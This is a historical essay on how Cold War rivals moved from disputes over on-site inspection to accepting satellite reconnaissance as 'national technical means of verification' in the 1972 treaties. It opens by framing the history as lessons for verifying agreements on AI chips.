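# How Cold War spying became accepted arms-control verification, and what that means for tracking AI chips

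## Why inspection failed and what verification needs

In arms control, rival states agree to limit their weapons. Verification is how each state judges whether the others are keeping the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union began discussing nuclear arms control in 1946, but for most of the next 25 years they disagreed over inspection. The Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, and the Soviet government regarded such inspectors as spies. The two powers got past this dispute by monitoring each other from a distance, with the satellites, radars and listening posts they already used for spying. Their 1972 treaties protected these devices under the name "national technical means of verification".

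The same question has returned with AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. To deny advanced chips to its rival China, the United States restricts their sale and is now building tools to track exported chips. Some researchers would instead use chip-based tools to check agreements. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, proposed using mechanisms built onto the chips to verify rules on training large models. Baker argued from the nuclear record that states could come to accept this if inspection did not expose the chip owner's data and software.

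### Monitoring and verification

Specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. Monitoring is collecting observations that bear on an obligation in an agreement. Verification is judging whether a party is meeting that obligation, and Edward Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, places that judgment at the political level. American practice divides the work in the same way. According to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the State Department prepares the formal verification assessment that accompanies a treaty to the Senate, while the intelligence agencies write a separate monitoring assessment if the Senate requests one. Inspectors in the field only monitor. Ifft explains that they may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", because the judgment may need information that nobody could gather at one place on one day.

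Several steps lie between an observation and a judgment. *Verification*, the first chapter of a mid-1980s book from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes them. If a seismograph records a tremor, for example, someone has to put the record into usable form, a seismologist has to analyse it, and someone has to decide whether an earthquake or a forbidden nuclear test caused the tremor. If it looks like a test, officials weigh how much it matters, and the government chooses a response, which may be anything from silence to leaving the treaty. Politics matters more at each step. SIPRI observes that people usually agree fairly easily on what the evidence contains but have far more trouble agreeing on what it means.

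False alarms complicate every stage of verification. A more sensitive system catches more violations but also flags more innocent events that resemble them. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes the system to miss some real violations. Designers can adjust this tradeoff but not eliminate it, and a government that makes an accusation based on a false alarm suffers political damage.

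A verifier also needs to know exactly what the agreement limits. The Americans learned this after 1972, when they complained about changes to Soviet missiles that the agreed text did not clearly forbid. According to *The Faces of Verification* (Perry 1977), Defense Secretary James Schlesinger conceded that the United States could at most accuse the Soviets of breaching the American interpretation of a unilateral American statement, and he doubted that the statement bound the Soviet Union to anything.

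A treaty must then limit something that the available instruments can count. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and takes a long time to build, so a camera overhead can find it. A cruise missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and satellite images cannot show which. Soviet negotiators worried about this in the 1970s.

How large a breach would matter is a harder question, because it depends on what people think weapons are for. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* gives the example of a proposed halt to the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium in bombs. Its proponents would have accepted the monitoring as adequate if it had a reasonable chance of catching secret production that exceeded a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. That averaged one per cent of the stockpile a year, which came to 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium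 or one tonne of plutonium, enough for at least 1,000 weapons annually. Harold Brown, President Carter's former defense secretary, said that a president who defended such a standard would quite likely end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations called a treaty adequately verifiable if American intelligence would detect any militarily significant cheating in time for the United States to respond effectively. Brown defended this standard by arguing that a cheater would face a "double bind," since any cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time and any small enough to escape notice would not be worth the risk. SIPRI concluded from almost forty years of experience that no other standard could keep a verification system workable.

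The argument works well where both sides already own thousands of weapons and a few more change little. It also depends on a government acting on what it sees. Perry doubted that this would happen, because a slow, low-profile build-up would yield only ambiguous signs, and a democracy might hesitate to rearm in response to them. Others demanded proof that the Soviet Union was hiding nothing. No monitoring system can provide that, since an inspector may always have looked in the wrong place or on the wrong day.

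### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and a single secret programme could have changed the balance completely. On 14 June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented *The Baruch Plan* (1946) in a speech to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. It called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, beginning with the raw material, and license and inspect the rest. The authority's staff would have free access to every country. Under the plan, no state could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment.

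The plan would have made a dual-use industry easier to inspect by allowing only the Authority to run dangerous plants. If inspectors found anyone else running one, that alone would be a warning, and they would not have to work out what the plant was for. Baruch wanted the warning early because he estimated that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would give up its bombs only when the control system was working.

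Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the same steps in the opposite order. States would first outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons, then discuss how to make sure everyone obeyed. According to the history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office for scientific information, he also refused to give up the veto and later declared the American proposals unacceptable "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

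The dispute over whether inspection or disarmament should come first outlived both plans. The Americans thought a promise to disarm was worthless without assured checks, while the Soviet government regarded checks on its military without disarmament as espionage. In the late 1950s the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin compared the American approach to arguing over whether to keep a bearskin in the refrigerator or in mothballs while the bear was still alive in the woods. An American could have answered that countries should find out whether disarmament can be verified before they take the risk of disarming.

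The Soviet Union had practical as well as principled reasons for its position. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Cables from his personal files, introduced in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, worried in the autumn of 1946 about how their resistance looked. A scientific adviser warned Molotov that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose the whole idea of control. In November Stalin approved a call for "special inspection bodies" within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. The Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals with ten votes in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Council stopped the plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given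 up his own bomb, and better wording on inspection seems unlikely to have changed that. Molotov's complaint that the plan preserved the American monopoly was self-serving, but it was accurate until the plan's stages were complete.

### Secrecy and Open Skies

Mutual inspection would have revealed far more new information about the Soviet Union than about the United States. The United States already published its defence budgets, held congressional hearings on its weapons and had a trade press that described them in detail, while the Soviet Union published almost nothing. Secrecy was one of the few military advantages the Soviet Union had as the weaker power, and an equal exchange of inspectors would have removed it in return for little that the Soviets could not already read at home. But there was political pressure for inspection in the United States, because a treaty needed the approval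 of two-thirds of the Senate, and sceptical senators asked how anyone would know if the Soviets cheated.

Moscow's position softened after Stalin's death in 1953. On 10 May 1955 the Soviet delegation in the UN Disarmament Subcommittee offered international control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main motor highways and aerodromes during the first stage of disarmament. The posts would give warning if an army was massing for a surprise attack. The American delegate, James Wadsworth, welcomed the offer as a reversal of the Soviet line. A week later the United States broke off the talks, against Soviet wishes, and it later withdrew its earlier positions on levels of disarmament. The May offer shows that historians at the U.S. State Department are too sweeping when they write of an established Soviet policy of rejecting international inspections "in any form".

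President Eisenhower proposed a different idea at the four-power summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. The United States and the Soviet Union would exchange blueprints of their military establishments and allow each other unlimited aerial reconnaissance. The proposal, soon known as Open Skies, was partly meant to reduce the secrecy around Soviet military activity, according to the study *Open Skies*. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, called it an espionage plot, and the Soviet government rejected it.

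American leaders did fear a surprise attack, and SIPRI cites documents that leave little doubt about this. The same documents show that the United States already had the weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces and mainly lacked accurate targets. The photographs would have both eased that fear and supplied targets, since a picture that shows no bombers preparing to take off also shows where the airfield is. The Soviet Union had the smaller arsenal and faced an enemy that was short of targets, so refusing was sensible whatever Eisenhower intended. Many have suspected that he made the offer expecting Moscow to reject it.

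### Bargaining over the test ban

In the talks on banning nuclear tests, which began in the late 1950s, the dispute narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors wherever their instruments could not tell the two apart. They first claimed the right to inspect any unidentified event, then asked to inspect a fraction of these events, and then asked for a fixed quota of 20 inspections a year. Under President Kennedy they came down to between 10 and 20, then eight, then seven, and were privately prepared to accept six. The Soviet side moved from none to three and stayed there.

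The Americans always insisted that the number of inspections was a technical matter, while the Soviets said it was a political one. The Soviets had the stronger argument. Seismologists can estimate the chance that a network will detect a blast of a given size, but they cannot say how high that chance has to be. A government that wants to be sure of catching a cheat may demand 90 per cent, while 30 per cent might be enough to deter one. A growing number of American experts came to think that three inspections would deter cheating. But the two sides were further apart than the difference between three and seven suggests, because inspections at the other side's demand raised practical and political problems that agreeing on a number would not solve. Moscow also offered to host "black boxes", unmanned seismic stations that foreign scientists could visit, but Washington did not accept. The 1963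 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside the other's territory, but it did not ban underground tests.

An exchange in 1961 shows why agreement on general disarmament was no easier. The two governments had just signed a statement of principles when Kennedy's adviser John McCloy added that inspectors must check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed. His counterpart, Valerian Zorin, replied that the Soviet Union favoured strict control over disarmament but would not allow control over armaments. Both had a point, since watching a hundred missiles burn proves little if inspectors don't know how many remain, but a list of the remaining missiles and their locations would show the other side where to strike.

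By one count, 20 of 22 American verification proposals and six of nine Soviet ones included intrusive checks, but both governments made some offers for show, expecting the other to refuse. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in the strategic arms talks that opened in 1969, wrote that President Nixon told his team to raise on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that the condition had little or no chance of being accepted. The Americans were not eager to be inspected either. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would enjoy having Soviet colonels walk through its secret workshops. According to Perry, Washington became privately willing in July 1968 to accept arms control without close inspection, but it kept asking for inspectors in public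 until 1970.

### Photographs, signals and seismic records

Without inspectors, each side had to rely on its intelligence services. SIPRI's *The technology of verification* describes the instruments of verification as exactly those of military intelligence, and very few of them began as anything else. Diplomats came to call these methods "non-intrusive", an odd word for photographing a country from above, intercepting its communications and questioning people who had visited it. They used the term because nobody had to enter the other side's territory.

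Satellite photographs became the most important source. Their detail depends on the scale of the image, which equals the camera's focal length divided by its altitude. From 200 kilometres up, an ordinary camera with a focal length of 5 centimetres would fit 4 kilometres of ground into one millimetre of film. An instrument with the Space Telescope's focal length of 57.6 metres would fit 3.5 metres into the same millimetre. With the sharpest film, it could theoretically record details about 4 millimetres across on the ground, but vibration, the finite width of the mirror and unsteady air make the real limit much coarser. Such a camera would also photograph an area only 800 metres wide, so analysts have to decide beforehand where to point it. Cloud blocks its view, and it may miss a well-camouflaged object.

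Intercepted signals, such as radio conversations and the performance data (telemetry) that a missile sends to the ground during a test flight, can reveal things that no photograph shows. Collecting them requires an antenna in the right place, which is often in another country. The United States lost its listening posts in Iran, and the loss became an argument in the Senate against a treaty. Host countries have no right to see what the antennas on their soil collect. Computers select messages by key words or by particular pairs of sender and receiver, but a short list of these misses things and a long one selects more than analysts can read. The other side can also encrypt its signals.

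The main evidence for underground nuclear tests comes from seismic instruments, which measure movements of the ground. The wave from an explosion weakens with distance and has to stand out against the earth's constant background trembling, so the chance of detection depends on how strong the signal is compared with the noise at each station. Seismologists can combine the chances for many stations to work out how small a test the network would detect. Analysts then have the harder job of telling the explosion from an earthquake and estimating its yield, the energy released, from the size of the signal. A state that wants to cheat can try to make a sizeable test look like a small one by muffling the blast, for instance by setting it off in a large underground cavity.

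## Reconnaissance satellites go from protest to tolerance, 1957–1970

Satellite photographs could substitute for inspectors only if the photographed country tolerated the satellites, and in the early 1960s the Soviet Union did not. Its delegates at the United Nations called photography from orbit espionage and asked other governments to condemn it. They stopped in 1963 but never conceded that the Americans were right. For the rest of the decade, the two powers photographed each other although no agreed rule allowed it.

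### Sputnik and the U-2

Every state controls the air above its territory, but the aviation conventions that recognise this control do not set its upper limit. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. No government complained that Sputnik or the satellites that followed had violated its territory. *Reconnaissance Satellites*, a 1967 legal study by Soraghan, reports that many lawyers thought this silence had created a custom under which a satellite could lawfully pass over any country. States had not agreed where airspace ended, but most writers put the limit above the height at which aircraft fly and no higher than the lowest orbit in which a satellite can stay up for long.

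The custom settled whether a satellite could pass overhead but left open whether it could carry a camera. Until May 1960, the United States photographed the Soviet Union from the U-2, a high-flying spy plane. The flights over Soviet territory ended that month, after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. President Eisenhower defended the flights as necessary, but they were plainly illegal because they entered another country's airspace. American officials soon began to argue that satellites were different because they flew outside any country's jurisdiction. RAND's *Space Technology and National Security* (1965), the text of a lecture to State Department officials, traces the American legal position to this distinction.

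The loss of the plane also made Washington wary of publicity. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Eisenhower and Kennedy both worried that if they admitted what their satellites could do, Soviet leaders might go beyond protests and interfere with them. Eisenhower personally approved each use of GRAB, a satellite that intercepted Soviet radar signals, as he had each U-2 flight over the Soviet Union. Richelson's *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance* describes how Kennedy put the whole programme under strict secrecy early in his presidency. By then it included satellites that returned photographic film to earth.

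### What the cameras could see

The first American reconnaissance satellite programme, code-named CORONA, photographed wide areas. GAMBIT, which followed, photographed chosen places in more detail. The public knew neither name, and in 1962 the Defense Department also stopped using the public names of its reconnaissance satellites. Outsiders had to estimate what the cameras could do from the rockets they saw launched and the ordinary principles of optics.

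They combined the scale number S, altitude divided by focal length, with R, the number of lines per millimetre that the film can separate. Since a foot contains about 300 millimetres, the width on the ground of the finest pattern that the film can record is roughly:

ground resolution in feet = S / (300 × R)

Soraghan assumed normal film with 40 lines to the millimetre. Satellites on survey flights, at scale numbers between 800,000 and 200,000, would then have a ground resolution between 67 and 17 feet. Larger satellites in lower orbits went back to photograph anything suspicious, and at a scale number of 100,000 they would reach about 8 feet. A camera with a focal length of 12 feet and film of 100 lines to the millimetre could in theory reach 2.2 feet from about 150 miles up, although Soraghan doubted that any satellite had yet achieved 2 feet in regular use. One expert put the U-2's resolution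 at five to seven feet.

To identify an object, an analyst needs a picture about five times sharper than one that only shows that something is there. A resolution of 75 to 100 feet should be enough to find missile launch pads and large airfields, according to a report on a 1958 conference about surprise attack, but many sites would need a second, closer look. Satellites and aircraft therefore complemented each other. With a wide enough lens, one satellite 150 miles up could cover about six million square miles a day, far more than any aircraft could. Because television transmission blurred the pictures too much, the Americans largely relied on returning the film. The photographs were therefore out of date when analysts received them, which made them far better for counting launch sites than for warning of an attack.

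### The quarrel at the United Nations

In September 1962 the Soviet Union submitted a draft declaration of principles to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. The draft, reprinted in Christol's *The International Law of Outer Space*, declared in its eighth principle that using satellites to collect intelligence in foreign territory was "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space". This was softer than the draft's language on using space for war propaganda, which "shall be prohibited", and the contrast suggests that the softer wording was deliberate. But the draft would still have put UN members on record against spy satellites, and Soviet delegates argued in debate that such satellites were already illegal.

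A companion draft on rescuing astronauts would have had more practical effect. It required states to return foreign spacecraft that landed on their soil, provided that the craft carried national markings and the launching state had announced the launch. It excluded any craft carrying devices for collecting intelligence. American satellites sent their film down from orbit in capsules, so this clause would have entitled the Soviet Union to keep any capsule that landed on its territory. The American draft of that December required states to return every stray space vehicle and did not mention cameras.

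The American case rested partly on the word "peaceful". Both powers had said they wanted space used for peaceful purposes, but Soviet spokesmen took this to exclude anything military, while the Americans took it to exclude only aggression. The UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force, and an unarmed camera involves neither. American lawyers also claimed a right of self-defence. They argued that the Soviet Union could learn a great deal from an open society, and that the United States was entitled to make up for Soviet secrecy.

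The main American argument, though, concerned where the satellite was. On 3 December 1962 Senator Albert Gore, an American delegate, told the General Assembly's First Committee that observing a country from space was as lawful as observing it from the high seas. The Soviet delegate Nikolai Fedorenko answered the following April that the seas were not so free, since maritime states declared danger zones and prohibited areas, and air defence identification zones lay along the coasts of North America. Other Soviet speakers added that the camera's position did not matter, because recording what a sovereign state kept secret was an intrusion from anywhere.

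Soraghan considered this a new idea in international law, since it attached sovereignty to information instead of territory and let each state decide which information was covered. It also conflicted with ordinary practice, because states, including the Soviet Union, routinely watched one another's coasts from the sea. Nearly every country punishes spies under its own laws, but no country that had been spied on had claimed compensation under international law. Soraghan also argued that espionage traditionally meant secretly entering another country's territory, which satellites did not do. The American position was weaker on secrecy than on territory, because the United States was hiding its satellites' missions.

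The delegate from Hungary, a Soviet ally, criticized that secrecy the day after Gore spoke. According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 1291st Meeting* (1962), he cited press reports of up to twenty American reconnaissance satellite launches and accused the United States of hiding them despite its promise to report every launch. He added that if the United States believed it had a right to spy on other countries, it had to accept that they could do the same. He meant this as a reproach, but American officials had already accepted it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space* (1963), Howard Taubenfeld, a law professor, recalled that Donald Quarles, a former deputy secretary of defense, had once said the United States would not object to Soviet surveillance satellites.

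The hardest Soviet argument to answer was that photographs supply targets, which had already counted against Open Skies. Khrushchev said that a country would want to know where missile bases were only if it planned to destroy them in a first strike. Soraghan replied that an attacker would keep some missiles in reserve, and the victim would need to know where those were to hit back. But Taubenfeld conceded that information useful for keeping the peace would also be useful if war broke out.

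The Soviet position drew considerable sympathy from nonaligned countries and even from some Western observers, according to RAND. Britain, however, objected that some of the Soviet principles were too political for a legal declaration. In December 1962 the General Assembly sent all the drafts back to the committee.

### Secrecy without denial

The US government had settled its own approach that summer. In May 1962 Kennedy ordered a review by officials from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, NASA, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites. On 10 July he accepted most of their recommendations in a decision known as NSC Action 2454. The Committee on Satellite Reconnaissance Policy's *Report on Political and Informational Aspects of Satellite Reconnaissance Policy* contains the recommendations.

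The committee admitted that no settled law governed outer space. It thought the United States had the stronger case, because observation from outside a state's jurisdiction was well established and nobody had objected to photographs taken by astronauts or by Tiros, an American weather satellite. It conceded that spy satellites revealed much more than Tiros did, but thought the precedent still helped. American officials were to say in public that outer space was as free as the high seas and to avoid implying that reconnaissance was not a peaceful use of space.

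They were also to avoid the word "reconnaissance" where they could and say "observation" or "photographic" satellites instead. The committee wanted a study of whether sometimes calling weather satellites "photographic" would help the public get used to the idea. The government would still keep the missions of individual military launches secret and describe all the launches as parts of one broad programme. It would say nothing about how well its reconnaissance satellites worked.

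An earlier version, the CIA's *Draft Report on Satellite Reconnaissance Programs*, explains why the officials did not go further and deny the programme altogether. The government had already acknowledged that it was developing such satellites. Launching them unregistered and publicly denying them would undermine the claim that they were legitimate, and would break the registration practice that the United States had proposed to the UN. The officials still recommended studying how to launch in complete secrecy in case the Soviet Union found effective countermeasures. They also advised against forcing a vote on the principle in any international forum unless the United States was sure of a majority.

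The secrecy was meant to avoid a public challenge from Moscow. The committee had little doubt that the Soviet government knew about the satellites and could work out roughly what they saw from the cameras of the captured U-2. It feared that if American officials boasted, Soviet leaders would feel obliged to react very strongly to protect their prestige, and that hard evidence might let them start a major political campaign. The committee also thought that the Soviet Union might have some ability to attack satellites by 1963. The United States probably could not stop it from trying, but it could help make an attack politically damaging. Officials were therefore to keep American anti-satellite work out of public view and spread the idea that attacking another country's spacecraft in peacetime was illegal.

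Under this policy, American negotiators could not explain to friendly governments why they resisted seemingly harmless proposals, such as advance notice of every launch. The committee warned that the issues were "better understood by our enemies than by our friends" and recommended explaining them orally to selected allies and neutrals, without leaving evidence that the Soviet bloc could use. Most members opposed including launch notice in a package of measures to reduce the risk of war, because it would help the Soviets hide things when a satellite passed and perhaps attack the satellite. The arms control agency's representative thought that leaving it out would look suspicious. The problem he raised would last as long as the secrecy did, because a government that wants to be trusted on arms control has trouble explaining what it will not disclose.

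### Why the protests stopped

The Soviet Union backed down in stages. In the spring of 1963 its UN delegates stopped demanding an immediate legal ban on all military uses of space and said the question would have to wait for general disarmament. But they continued to oppose reconnaissance satellites. The draft declaration they submitted on 16 April repeated the clause against intelligence satellites, and in May one delegate called espionage inadmissible "in any environment". In September the Soviet jurist Yevgeny Korovin still argued in a Moscow journal that spying from space was illegal.

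After that, the Soviet Union stopped making the legal claim. Soraghan found no Soviet mention of it in the UN committee's meetings that September and November. According to RAND's lecturer, the Soviet delegate's earlier demand had delayed the committee's declaration of principles for months, and dropping it allowed the declaration to go ahead. The General Assembly unanimously adopted the declaration, which does not mention reconnaissance, on 13 December 1963. In 1964 the Soviet Union submitted a new draft on returning spacecraft without the earlier explicit exception for intelligence devices. India's delegate said the omission "was understandable".

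By then the Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites. One outside count lists three reconnaissance flights in 1962, eight in 1963 and thirteen in 1964, and another gives a total of at least 47 by March 1966. In the summer of 1963, Khrushchev reportedly told Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister, that some arms control agreements would not need inspectors on the ground because satellites could do the work. Not long before he fell from power in October 1964, he publicly boasted that Soviet satellites were photographing American military installations. After such statements, the Soviet government could hardly keep calling satellite reconnaissance a crime. But having its own satellites doesn't fully explain the change, because it kept up its legal campaign for months after its flights began. It may have taken that long for the pictures to become more useful than the complaint,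 or for the diplomats to catch up with the military.

The difficulty of attacking satellites explains less of the Soviet shift to tolerance. Soviet forces could shoot down a U-2, but a satellite was a much harder target, and the American committee believed that technical measures could keep its programme going even under attack. That helps explain why the Soviet Union did not attack satellites, but not why it stopped protesting, since a speech at the United Nations takes almost no effort and a state that cannot shoot satellites down has even more reason to complain about them.

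Washington never announced that it was photographing the Soviet Union, so Soviet leaders could drop their protests without appearing to back down before a public challenge. This silence made the retreat easier once Moscow had some other reason for it, but it cannot alone explain the timing, because Washington had also been silent throughout 1962 and the spring of 1963, when the protests were loudest.

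The improvement in relations that produced the partial test ban of August 1963 best fits the date when the Soviet Union stopped calling reconnaissance satellites illegal. Khrushchev made his remark to Spaak just before the treaty was concluded. Under the treaty, each side relied on detecting the other's tests from outside, which made it awkward to condemn watching from a distance. But Soviet writers dropped only the claim that American satellites broke international law and went on attacking them as spying for years, so friendlier relations cannot be the whole explanation either. Soraghan suggested that the Soviet Union may have wanted to preserve its own freedom to use space for military purposes, which a strict reading of "peaceful" would have ruled out.

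The Soviet Union's own satellites are the most convincing explanation for why the change lasted, because they gave Moscow a continuing interest in the freedom to observe from orbit, which it had opposed. The test ban probably explains the timing. The evidence includes no Soviet record that would settle the question, and American analysts at the time were guessing from speeches.

They were also unsure that the change would hold. RAND's lecturer warned in February 1965 that the Soviet Union had dropped its demand without agreeing with the American position. In private talks on returning spacecraft, Soviet negotiators had made clear they would not hand back a reconnaissance payload. Khrushchev had since been replaced, and nobody knew whether Leonid Brezhnev and the other new leaders shared his relaxed view of satellites. The lecturer concluded that Khrushchev's remarks amounted to a tacit admission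 that observation from space was permissible. Because the admission was only tacit, the Soviet government could easily withdraw it without explaining why.

### What the 1967 treaty leaves unsaid

Neither government used the Outer Space Treaty to write the rule down. In January 1967 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 59 other countries signed the treaty, which makes outer space free for exploration and use by all states. It does not mention reconnaissance. Its fourth article reserves the moon and other celestial bodies for peaceful purposes but does not apply that restriction to earth orbit, where the satellites were.

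The United States and the Soviet Union left orbit out deliberately. Both their drafts had limited the peaceful-use restriction to the moon and celestial bodies. India proposed extending it to all of outer space, and Argentina and the United Arab Republic also pressed for broader wording, but the two powers refused. The American representative, Arthur Goldberg, replied that the negotiators should concentrate on what they could achieve. Extending the restriction would have forced the two powers to decide whether a spy satellite was peaceful, the question that had divided them since 1962. Leaving orbit out let both sign while keeping their satellites and their opposing definitions of "peaceful".

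The treaty also requires states to act in space "in accordance with international law". An American lawyer could read this as permitting reconnaissance, since no rule forbade observation from outside a country's territory, while a Soviet lawyer could repeat the arguments of 1962 and read it as a prohibition. Soraghan concluded that the wording left the legal status of reconnaissance as it had been before 1963 and that the Soviet Union could renew its objection at any time.

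The satellites' legal protection was just as weak. Under the 1963 declaration, states were supposed to consult one another before any activity that might harmfully interfere with others' peaceful exploration and use of space. The declaration did not forbid interference, and a state that regarded spy satellites as unpeaceful could argue that the duty to consult did not cover them. The United States and the Soviet Union did not clearly promise to leave each other's satellites alone until the 1972 arms treaties.

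### An arrangement that nobody announced

The tolerance of the late 1960s therefore depended on restraint by both governments. The Soviet Union stopped claiming that reconnaissance was illegal, and the United States did not make it admit that it had been wrong. Both kept launching satellites, so each also had something to lose if the other began shooting them down. This safeguard had not existed when only the Americans had cameras in orbit.

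American officials continued to treat publicity as the main danger. In March 1967 *The New York Times* reported that President Johnson had mentioned satellite spying, but the government did not formally acknowledge its photographic satellites until President Carter did so in 1978. By 1967 the caution was partly habit. The Committee on Satellite Reconnaissance Policy had wanted to avoid provoking the Soviet government while it was campaigning against the satellites, and that campaign had ended more than three years earlier. But the Soviet Union could still have revived its complaint or built weapons to attack satellites, and secrecy also hid the cameras' limits from anyone trying to evade them.

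As talks on limiting strategic missiles approached, the old policy of secrecy became harder to sustain. If satellites were going to check an agreement, American negotiators would have to discuss them with the Soviets, even though the US government did not admit to having them. In September 1968 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency proposed guidance on how to handle the subject in the talks, and the State Department offered its own proposal in May 1969. Officials also had to consider what they would give away about US intelligence by revealing a violation.

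According to The Space Review, declassified documents show surprisingly little early doubt in Washington that satellites could verify a strategic arms treaty, and by the early 1970s some people appear to have overestimated what the satellites could do. The doubts came from the people who built and operated the satellites, who knew how much the cameras missed.

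## The 1972 treaties and their verification clauses

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against incoming missiles. Each side could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors in each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land and in submarines for five years.

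Neither the ABM Treaty nor the Interim Agreement provided for inspectors. Article XII of the treaty and Article V of the agreement contain the same three paragraphs, under which each side would use its own intelligence equipment to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's equipment. The promise in the ABM Treaty lasted from 3 October 1972, when the treaty entered into force, until the United States withdrew in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

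### Where the phrase came from

Perry traced the term "national technical means" to the test-ban talks. In his account, negotiators began to speak of "existing means of detection" in 1961, the Soviet side added the word "technical", and the phrase went into the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

The text of the 1963 treaty does not support Perry's account. Its five articles cover the ban, amendments, signature and ratification, duration and withdrawal, and the official languages, and none of them mentions detection or verification. Harris, in *Breakout*, a secret draft that RAND prepared for the arms control agency in about 1976, counted three agreements that protected national technical means, and the two oldest were the 1972 agreements. Perry may still be right that the words came up in the talks. Although the treaty did not provide for it, both governments expected to watch for forbidden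 tests from outside, and the United States did so with its Vela satellites, which could detect the flash of a nuclear explosion.

American papers from the SALT years suggest that the wording was settled late. In 1969 officials wrote of "national means of verification", and in December 1970 they were still discussing "national means" with the Soviets. By March 1972 the joint draft had the full treaty phrase. The idea was older, since Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, had publicly suggested in October 1967 getting around the inspection dispute by relying on "our own unilateral capability".

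"National" meant that each government would collect and judge its own evidence, with no international body and no duty to share its findings. "Technical" seems to have meant instruments rather than human agents, though nobody defined it. The phrase did not name any particular instrument, which suited both intelligence services.

### The satellite NASA wanted to build

In mid-May 1969, six months before the talks opened, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, sent a top-secret proposal to the heads of the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the arms control agency. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history based on declassified documents, describes the proposal. Paine warned that the United States would risk exposing its secret satellites if it relied on them to check a treaty. NASA offered to develop a separate satellite system, known to both countries and used only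 for verification. Neither government would have to admit to its other satellites, and if a secret satellite spotted a violation, the open system would provide a basis for challenging it.

The administration did not accept the proposal, and its reasons do not appear in the declassified record. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Background Paper on Arms Control Satellites*, an undated paper from some years later, examined a similar idea and found it mostly harmful. If the open satellite used the best American cameras, the Soviets would learn how to hide from them. If it used worse ones, its pictures probably could not prove a violation, and analysts would still need the secret satellites. The office estimated that a new system would cost about $500 million to develop.

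The paper also raised a legal objection. If the two governments named one satellite as the verification satellite, the Soviet Union could treat all the others as spy craft and feel free to interfere with them. The vague phrase avoided this problem because it could cover any satellite without naming one.

The phrase also fitted the American rule on the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance, which barred officials from publicly acknowledging that the United States had such satellites. The rule made the treaties harder to defend, because Congress and the public had to know something about the satellites to believe that anyone could check Soviet behaviour. In May 1972, at the opening of a classified museum display, Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, called the photographic satellite the "primary means of verification for SALT".

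People outside the government wrote freely about the satellites. Scientific American's *Reconnaissance and Arms Control* (1973) said that both countries relied chiefly on reconnaissance satellites to check the agreements. According to Harris, a writer in a Soviet research institute's journal made the same point about national means of verification in September 1974. The American government stayed officially silent about the satellites for another four years.

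### Lawful means of verification

In the text reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, the first paragraph commits each party to use the national technical means "at its disposal" in a manner "consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". It does not list those principles. The Americans believed that observation from orbit was lawful, but the Soviets had never agreed.

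In 1970 Soviet negotiators made clear that they distinguished permissible national means from espionage, but their only example of espionage, given informally, was the U-2. Perry noted that nobody established whether they objected to a plane entering their airspace or to the detail in its photographs. If they objected to the detail, a sufficiently good satellite might one day count as espionage too. The American delegation did not press the question.

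Instead, the Americans planned to add an "interpretive statement" to the negotiating record. It would repeat the first paragraph and add that neither side had to change how it currently used its national technical means. Working-level Soviet officials agreed to say nothing when the Americans introduced it, which would have looked like consent.

On 2 February 1972 the Soviets changed their minds. *A Relevant Issue for SALT VII, Helsinki* (1972), a memorandum by Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the National Reconnaissance Office, paraphrases the reply they now intended to give. It said that Article XII was adequate, that national means should operate in accordance with international law, and that if the American means were legal, no clarification was necessary. The "if" was a problem for Washington because a statement meant to remove doubt about the satellites would have drawn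 a formal Soviet expression of doubt.

American agencies disagreed about what to do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted both sides to agree that current practices were legal, and would accept an American statement only if the Soviets stayed silent. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted a statement on record, while the State Department, the CIA and the arms control agency preferred none. Coyle reported the fear that without a statement the Soviet Union could later challenge American satellites or "third country ground stations", the American radars and listening posts in countries near the Soviet border.

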